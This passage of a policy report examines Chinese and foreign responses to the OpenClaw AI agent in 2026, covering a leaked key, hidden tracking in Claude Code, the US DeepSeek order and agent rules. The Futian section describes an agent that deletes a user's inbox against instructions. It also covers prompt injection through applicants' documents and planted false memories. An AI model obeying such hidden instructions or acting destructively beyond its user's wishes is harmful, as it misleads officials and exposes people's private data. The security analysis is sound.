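### The private key in Qihoo 360's version

Qihoo 360 soon showed how a Chinese version of OpenClaw can introduce its own weakness. The company released an OpenClaw-based assistant called 360 Security Claw, according to OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product*. CyberInsider's *Qihoo 360's new AI-powered security tool exposed SSL private key* reports that the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik found a private key in a credentials folder inside the installer. Anyone who downloaded the program could copy the key.

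A server uses a secret private key to prove its identity when a browser or app opens an encrypted connection. The matching certificate is public and lists the addresses the key is valid for. This certificate covered myclaw.360.cn and every address directly under it. Someone who had the key and could also redirect a user's traffic might impersonate those addresses without triggering a warning.

DomainTools' *Exposure of TLS Private Key for Myclaw 360* (2026) confirmed that the key was genuine by comparing it mathematically with the certificate, which was valid from 12 March 2026 to 12 April 2027. A replacement certificate with a new key appeared in public certificate logs on 16 March. DomainTools warned that an attacker could have read users' conversations with the assistant, altered its answers or sent malicious updates.

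Qihoo 360 gave a much milder account in a statement relayed by Coinlive, saying it had packed an internal certificate into the installer by mistake. The address led to 127.0.0.1, which a computer uses to refer to itself, so the certificate served only connections within the user's own machine. The company had applied to revoke the certificate and said ordinary users were unaffected.

If this is right, most of the scenarios in which an attacker impersonates a remote 360 server no longer apply, because the assistant did not use the address to reach one. DomainTools had inferred that such a server existed from the address and the usual design of AI assistants, and it acknowledged that the damage depended on whether 360 used the key in live services. Even if the company's account is right, an attacker who changed where the address led could have used the key until the revocation took effect.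 None of these sources reports a victim.

The certificate dates from the day after Bloomberg's report, so the leak cannot have influenced the notices. The mistake was also 360's and did not come from the foreign code. It shows that a Chinese agent used in place of a foreign one still needs inspecting, even if it comes from one of the country's largest security companies.

### When officials blamed the supplier

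On 8 July 2026 the NVDB issued a very different warning about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It said the tool posed "a serious threat" because a built-in monitoring mechanism could send sensitive information to a remote server without the user's consent. The information included users' locations and identifiers linked to their identity, according to China Economic Review's *China issues security alert over Claude Code* (2026).

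*Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already confirmed hiding code in the product to track users' locations. The company wanted to stop illicit distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. In its reply to the NVDB, Anthropic did not dispute the tracking but said that people in China had never had permission to use Claude Code.

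The NVDB's use of "backdoor" is debatable because the term usually means a hidden way into a system, and this code sent information out. The case still supports part of the foreign-origin argument more strongly than anything known about OpenClaw, because a foreign supplier added hidden code that remained in versions released from April to late June. However, the reports don't indicate that a government ordered the tracking or received the data.

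The NVDB's remedy was for users to uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to a newer one without the code. An upgraded copy would still be an American product connected to an American company, so the NVDB was objecting to what this supplier had done rather than to all American tools.

The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote about the risks of AI more broadly in an article of 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Stan (2026), in *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat*, reports that the article set out six risks. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI was making it much easier to find vulnerabilities and develop malware. He said this seriously endangered China's critical information infrastructure.

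Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Chen was concerned that an attacker abroad could use a powerful model to break into Chinese systems. Removing a foreign program from a clerk's computer does little to prevent such an attack, although an unpatched OpenClaw installation would be an easier target.

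Chen's article, translated by Cowhig (2026) in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, does place AI within a national contest, calling for a holistic approach to national security and self-reliance in developing AI. Martin adds that Chen listed espionage and data leaks among his concerns and criticised foreign "closed-source ecosystems". OpenClaw's open code would count in its favour on the last of these. The Cyberspace Administration's new AI governance framework, published the next day, concentrates on autonomous agents and robots and treats "loss of control" as a core risk, which can also arise with a Chinese agent.

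| Chinese measure or statement in 2026 | Named target | Stated danger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| January directive | Security products from American and Israeli companies | Data sent abroad and alleged intelligence ties | Replace them with domestic products |
| March notices, as reported | OpenClaw and "related apps" | Security, without a published explanation | Do not install, or seek approval; report existing copies |
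| NVDB guide, March | OpenClaw | Permissions, settings, plug-ins and errors | Use the official version with limited access |
| NVDB warning, July | Certain versions of Claude Code | Hidden code that sends user data to a server | Uninstall or upgrade |
| Chen's article, September | Two American AI models | Easier attacks on Chinese infrastructure | Build up China's controls on AI risks |

The July warning makes the silence about origin in March more informative, because it shows that the NVDB was willing to accuse a foreign supplier in public when it believed it had found hidden code. In March, the NVDB directed users to a foreign project's official releases. This is good evidence of the NVDB's own view of OpenClaw, but weaker evidence of the views of the unknown bodies that wrote the notices, particularly because relations with American AI companies may have worsened between March and July.

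### The American order against DeepSeek

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did base a restriction on foreign origin. It ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and to remove those they had. The order dates from 24 July 2026, but DHS made it public only on 19 October, the day before it appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal.

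Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes DHS's reasons, which closely resemble the argument about OpenClaw. DeepSeek is based in China and has servers there, and DHS says Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure. Prompts from government staff could therefore give China useful intelligence. DHS adds that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities" and cites research that found critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

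The order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, the numbers that determine how a model responds, so an American company can run them on its own servers without sending prompts to China. If the order covers such a service, as its wording suggests, only the possibility of something harmful in the model could justify that part of it, because the service doesn't use DeepSeek's servers. That possibility is harder to rule out than harmful code in OpenClaw, because nobody can read a model's weights as a programmer reads source code.

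DHS named a supplier, cited the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and gave agencies 60 days to request an exception. DHS excluded national security systems, which a December 2025 law already addressed. The Chinese notices also allowed some use with approval, but no public text gives their legal basis or identifies a supplier as the danger.

China's foreign ministry responded that Washington was "overstretching the concept of national security". Beijing's January directive had used much the same reasoning about American and Israeli companies, with less published support. Both governments evidently treat a supplier's home country as a security risk when that country is on the other side.

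A government can also restrict software from its own country. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* reports that the US House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot assistant in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025 the House announced it would introduce Copilot with additional legal and data protections. Microsoft was an American company both times, so the House's decision depended on where the data went and under what conditions. The March notices that let staff use OpenClaw after approval look more like this case than like the order against DeepSeek.

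## Why state bodies were restricted while public use was encouraged

On 7 March 2026, four days before Bloomberg reported the notices, Shenzhen's Longgang district published a plan to subsidise work on OpenClaw. The two policies mostly affected different people, because most of the money was for private developers and start-ups, while the notices applied to people working for the state. They overlapped in public administration, where Longgang also wanted to reward OpenClaw projects and another Shenzhen district, Futian, had just introduced a similar agent at its service centres.

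### Subsidies in Longgang and Wuxi

Longgang hoped to attract developers and "one-person companies", businesses in which a single founder uses AI for work that employees would otherwise do. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) lists most of the sums on offer, and GMT Eight's *Local Policies Experiment With “Lobster” AI Agents Accelerate Into The Agent Era* (2026) adds the reward for demonstration projects:

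- up to 2 million yuan (about $290,000) for companies that contribute key code to leading AI communities
- up to 1 million yuan for demonstration projects, including ones in e-government
- half the cost of data services, and access to public data with personal identities removed
- three months of free computing for one-person companies, and 30% of their spending on language models, up to 1 million yuan a year
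- up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for promising young companies, as an investment in return for shares

Two days later the Wuxi National Hi-Tech District, in Jiangsu province, proposed 12 measures with individual support of up to 5 million yuan (about $727,000). The measures ranged from industrial uses to compliance, according to China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026).

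Both packages were drafts, although Yicai's *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity* called them "new policies". Longgang was taking public comments until 6 April, according to a Reuters story republished by The Standard as *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The sums are therefore proposed maximums and do not show what anyone received.

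Longgang's officials knew privacy was a concern. They were recruiting 100 people to test Xuanji, a storage device with OpenClaw preinstalled. The district marketed the device as keeping data on the user's own network instead of in the cloud.

Global Times reported Longgang's draft and the secrecy account's warning to government agencies in the same article, and did not treat them as contradictory. A start-up founder who loses her own files to a badly configured agent bears the harm herself, but an official who loses a ministry's files in the same way can harm people who never chose to take the risk.

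### Futian's government agent

Futian released its "AI Intelligent Employee 2.0" on 6 March and nicknamed it the "Government Lobster". The district had been using AI in its offices for a year. Global Times' *Shenzhen Futian launches DeepSeek-based AI employees and first national AI goverance regulations* (2025) describes 70 earlier assistants, built on a DeepSeek model, which did jobs such as correcting document formats.

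The new version carries out whole tasks. When a business applies to change its hygiene licence, the agent downloads and checks seven documents, including identity papers, and writes a report recommending a decision for staff to consider. According to *Futian unveils AI Intelligent Employee 2.0* (Wei, 2026), this takes a few minutes, compared with up to a working day for a manual check. The agent can also analyse thousands of consumer complaints, which used to take two weeks to a month.

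#### Is it really OpenClaw?

China Daily calls the underlying software, DinTal Claw, a localised version of OpenClaw. Xiao Yanghua, a Fudan University professor and chief scientist of the company Futian commissioned, also referred to agents "equipped with Open-Claw". But Wei reports that a Shenzhen company developed the core architecture independently. Xiao also said the code had been public since mid-January, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot.

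It is therefore unclear how much code the two programs share. If DinTal Claw's developers wrote their own code, Futian was using a rival product with a popular nickname rather than making an exception for OpenClaw. In that case, a notice that named only OpenClaw would not have covered it.

#### What is known of its safeguards

Four safeguards appear in the published accounts:

- The agent runs on the government external network, which links public offices for unclassified work, and relies on the security of the existing government cloud.
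- It has a base of nine simple tools, which the developer says makes it easier to control and audit.
- Staff review its reports on applications.
- The first agents are on trial at community service points, and the district says it will add more once it has confirmed that they are reliable and compliant.

These arrangements are much better than an employee's private installation, because the district knows where the agent is and what it is for. However, the accounts come from the district and its supplier, within days of the launch. They include no error rate, no independent security test and no description of the nine tools. If even one of those tools can run any command, the agent would have nearly as much power as OpenClaw.

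The hygiene licence also illustrates a risk that the published accounts do not address. Applicants supply the documents, so an applicant could hide instructions to the agent in them. The identity papers are private data. Two parts of Willison's lethal trifecta are therefore present, and the risk of data theft depends on the third, which is whether the agent can send anything out. If it can only write a report for staff, stealing data through it would be difficult, but a hidden instruction could still cause it to recommend approval. Staff who check only the report might miss this.

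Xiao praised the agent's long-term memory and its ability to learn from use. But a government agent that learns from applicants' documents would need protection against planted false memories, an attack that succeeded against OpenClaw.

Futian's system is good evidence that a local government can use an agent for a narrow task with staff checking the results, but weak evidence that the agent is secure. The system may also have conflicted with the October 2025 guidelines on government AI, which discourage county-level governments, including city districts, from building their own models. Futian could comply by running its agent on a model supplied by the city or province, but neither account names the model behind version 2.0.

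### A ban, prior approval or an isolated machine

Employers had three main options in March 2026, and the reported notices included at least two of them.

| Option | Risk it removes | Risk that remains | Benefit it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full ban on office devices | The agent cannot open files, use logins or spread an attack from those devices, provided staff obey. | Staff may use the agent at home or on a rented server with work files. | All uses, including harmless ones such as summarising published statistics |
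| Prior approval | The employer no longer has installations it does not know about, and can reject unsafe versions, models and add-ons. | An approved agent can still obey a hidden instruction or delete the wrong file. | Quick experiments, and small tasks that are not worth an application |
| Isolated deployment | The agent cannot reach the internal network or any file that staff have not given it. | It can leak or damage whatever staff do give it, and an outside model provider still receives the text. | Work with live mailboxes, calendars and internal systems, which is what many people want an agent for |

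A ban is the fastest of these to introduce. It needs no technical staff, which matters when an employer has just learned that an unknown number of people are running the program. Approval takes longer because someone must be able to tell a safe setup from a dangerous one.

Isolation limits damage the most while leaving the agent some use, but it requires money for machines and time to sort files. The options also work well together. A bank could order staff to remove OpenClaw, invite applications to use it, and approve only those that use a separate machine.

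How much a ban disrupts work depends on what else staff can use. Guangzhou opened a shared government AI platform in July 2026. One of its agents cut the time needed to draft a labour arbitration document from a day to 30 minutes, according to *将建50个政务智能体！广州“AI+政务”穗智政来了* (Fang, 2026). The figure comes from an official launch event, so it is probably a favourable case. Even so, a department with access to such an agent would lose little by forbidding OpenClaw. In early March few offices had an approved alternative, so a ban disrupted more work and staff had more reason to ignore it.

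### How Singapore and the Netherlands responded

The OpenClaw guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority in effect allows use within technical limits instead of banning it. Singapore had already issued a general governance framework for AI agents in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) describes that framework as "bottom-up" and China's later policy as "top-down", because Chinese ministries chose 19 priority uses for agents, including banking and e-government.

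The Dutch data protection authority was stricter, advising users and organisations in February 2026 not to run OpenClaw on systems that hold sensitive or confidential data. A Dutch ministry that followed this advice would keep the program off most of its office computers, as many Chinese state bodies did a month later.

The Dutch authority published its advice for everyone and based it on what a computer holds, regardless of who owns the computer. The Chinese notices were kept secret and covered the staff of particular employers. But the Dutch regulator also concluded that OpenClaw should be kept away from confidential files, and it had no ruling party to protect or dispute with OpenClaw's Austrian developer. The security risks were therefore enough to justify restrictions like China's, although Chinese officials may have had other motives as well.

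### Chinese policy on agents from April to December 2026

Chinese authorities kept advising people on how to run OpenClaw safely. After the guidelines of 22 March, CNCERT issued another advisory on secure deployment on 17 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment*.

#### The May document

On 8 May the Cyberspace Administration, the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued national guidelines on AI agents in general. The guidelines define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains a full translation.

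The document divides decisions into those only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. It requires that users keep the final say. Deleting an inbox would presumably need authorisation, but the document leaves such details to later rules.

The document also sets different levels of control for different uses. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators will decide where agents are permitted and can require filing, testing and product recalls. For lower-risk uses, such as daily entertainment and office work, the authorities will rely mainly on self-assessment, platform rules and industry self-regulation. It is unclear which level applies to an agent that drafts letters in a ministry, since the task is office work but the setting is sensitive. The clause does not list the sensitive sectors.

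The three bodies supported government use of agents, calling for ones that help with administrative approvals and answer policy questions around the clock. In finance, they called for agents that detect fraud and money laundering. They also encouraged open-source projects. In the accompanying interview, a Cyberspace Administration official repeated a State Council target of more than 70% adoption of new-generation devices, agents and similar applications by 2027. The document contains no penalties and does not mention the March notices.

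#### Standards and tests

Standards followed quickly, but few were binding. In June the authorities published eight standards on how agents identify themselves, find one another and use tools. Science and Technology Daily's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布* (2026) describes these as guidance documents. Cao (2026), in *AI agents get 'digital ID cards' under China's first connectivity standard*, compares the identity system to identity cards. This system could help an administrator work out which agent sent a request, but it would not stop an agent from following malicious instructions in a document.

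CAICT had planned to test the trustworthiness of OpenClaw and similar agents from late March. It also worked with the website of the Xinhua news agency on a guide that grades assistant agents from L1, which has basic protection, to L5, which should withstand advanced, persistent attackers. For government use, the guide recommends keeping data inside the organisation's own domain, connecting agents to a unified identity system, and having people review the results. It also calls for checks on ideological content, according to Xinhua's *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (2026). The guide is voluntary, and it recommends building agents on authoritative sources of knowledge such as Xinhua's own, which gives Xinhua an interest in that recommendation.

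Two proposed standards would have more force. One, a draft for government mobile apps published on 26 June, would require operators to record an agent's decisions, the tools it used and the data it opened. It would also bar apps from calling unapproved outside interfaces (Yuan, 2026, *如何接入AI服务有规定！政务App强制国标征求意见*). The draft would not formalise the March notices, because an official's private copy of OpenClaw is not a government app, but it applies the same principle of requiring approval before connection.

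In July the standards authorities approved work on a mandatory standard called *Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications*. The Cyberspace Administration oversees it, and CNCERT is a lead drafter. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (2026), from People's Posts and Telecommunications News, describes the standard as covering agents offered to the public. It is uncertain whether it will affect a ministry's internal agents.

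More rules are likely. The legal scholar Zhao Jingwu reported in Legal Daily on 4 December 2026 (*合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*) that a new five-year national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents. The plan also provides for security risk assessments of AI applications in key fields.

#### Official agents in place of private ones

While these rules were taking shape, governments provided their own agents to staff. By July, Guangzhou's platform had 28 agents, with 50 planned by the end of the year, and its office assistant was available to 26,000 public employees. In August, Guangdong province released a toolkit for civil servants, which *从“会聊天”到“能办事”，政务AI迈出关键一步* (People's Daily, 2026) described as a step from AI that chats to AI that gets things done. Shanghai Government Procurement invited bids of up to 66 million yuan for shared agents on the city's own platform,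 with work running until the end of 2027.

The state was already planning supervised use of many other agents when the March notices interrupted unsupervised use of OpenClaw, so this approach was not a reaction to OpenClaw alone. The October 2025 guidelines had encouraged departments to explore agents. In December 2025, CAICT and Peking University published a study of government agents, which they saw moving from trials to large-scale use.

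#### What happened to the notices

No authority is known to have published the notices by early December 2026, and no known report describes an employer withdrawing them or extending them to more people. But the notices were secret, so a bank could have relaxed its rule in another internal message without anyone outside noticing.

The question also became less pressing. By June many Chinese users were deleting OpenClaw because it was expensive to run, often got stuck and needed risky permissions, according to China Economic Weekly's *“全民养虾”退潮！龙虾“凉”了，但智能体更火了* (2026). Companies and public bodies were turning to other agents, including Tencent's and Moonshot's. Employers with an official assistant had little reason to reconsider OpenClaw.

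### Three explanations for the difference

#### State data carries higher stakes

If the sensitivity of state data explains the difference, officials should accept an agent in government once they control what it can access. They did so in Futian and Guangzhou, and some notices allowed OpenClaw itself with approval. The May document ties the strictness of control to the setting where an agent is used. The secrecy account's warning to government agencies also fits this explanation.

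A private hospital or payment company can hold data as sensitive as a ministry's, yet no reporting describes a similar order to such firms. CNCERT's warning to finance and energy companies was only advice. This may be partly because a ministry can tell its own staff what to install, whereas a regulator needs a legal basis and a means of enforcement to stop a private company from using a lawful program.

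The reported ban for military families fits this explanation less well, because most relatives do not have military files at home, though their phones could still reveal where a unit is or when it moves. The ban is also too thinly sourced to justify rejecting an explanation that fits nearly everything else.

#### Central and local governments want different things

Local governments compete for companies, jobs and tax revenue, while a secrecy office gains nothing from a new start-up and may be blamed for a leak. These different incentives probably explain why a subsidy plan and a warning could appear within days of each other, apparently without coordination.

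A split between Beijing and the cities does not explain why state employees in particular faced restrictions. If Beijing had opposed OpenClaw and the cities had defied it, we would expect central ministries to have discouraged agents in general or pressed Longgang to withdraw its draft. No such pressure is known. The Standard reported that Longgang presented its measures as part of the national "AI plus" plan. The central government also combined promotion with caution, since two of the bodies behind the May document, the Cyberspace Administration and MIIT, oversee the teams that published the best-known warnings.

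A list of the notices' recipients would be a better test of a split between central and local government. If only central bodies received the notices and local offices could still use OpenClaw, the case for a split would be much stronger. Bloomberg's sources mentioned government agencies and state firms but did not say which level they belonged to.

#### The Party fears losing control of a powerful technology

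Bloomberg suggested this motive and cited the Party's campaign against Alibaba as a precedent. It used "loss of control" to mean that the Party might lose power over a technology and the companies behind it. In Chinese security advice, the phrase usually means that an agent acts beyond its user's instructions, as in the case of Yue's inbox. An official warning about agents acting this way is therefore not evidence that the Party feared losing power.

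Some later measures do suggest a political interest in agents. About two weeks before the May document, Beijing blocked a foreign purchase of Manus, an AI agent company, and ordered the parties to undo the deal. *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now regards agents as strategically sensitive. The May document proposes registration platforms and digital identities for agents, and says agents should conform to mainstream social values. These measures would give the state more influence over who owns agents, which agents are in use and what they tell people.

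The March notices left the public free to use OpenClaw and did nothing to reduce the reach of the companies that offered it. Longgang's draft encouraged platforms to install it for free, as Tencent was doing. If the Party had feared the spread of the technology, it would more plausibly have started with app stores, cloud companies or the subsidies.

Concern about agents also extended beyond OpenClaw. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, describes a dispute over privacy and security three months earlier, when a smartphone with an agent built into its operating system went on sale in China. Like the public warnings about OpenClaw, that dispute was about what an agent can see and do on a person's device, though it is also compatible with political unease. An internal document that mentioned political influence, or a limit on use by the general public, would support Bloomberg's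 suggestion much more directly, but neither is known to exist.
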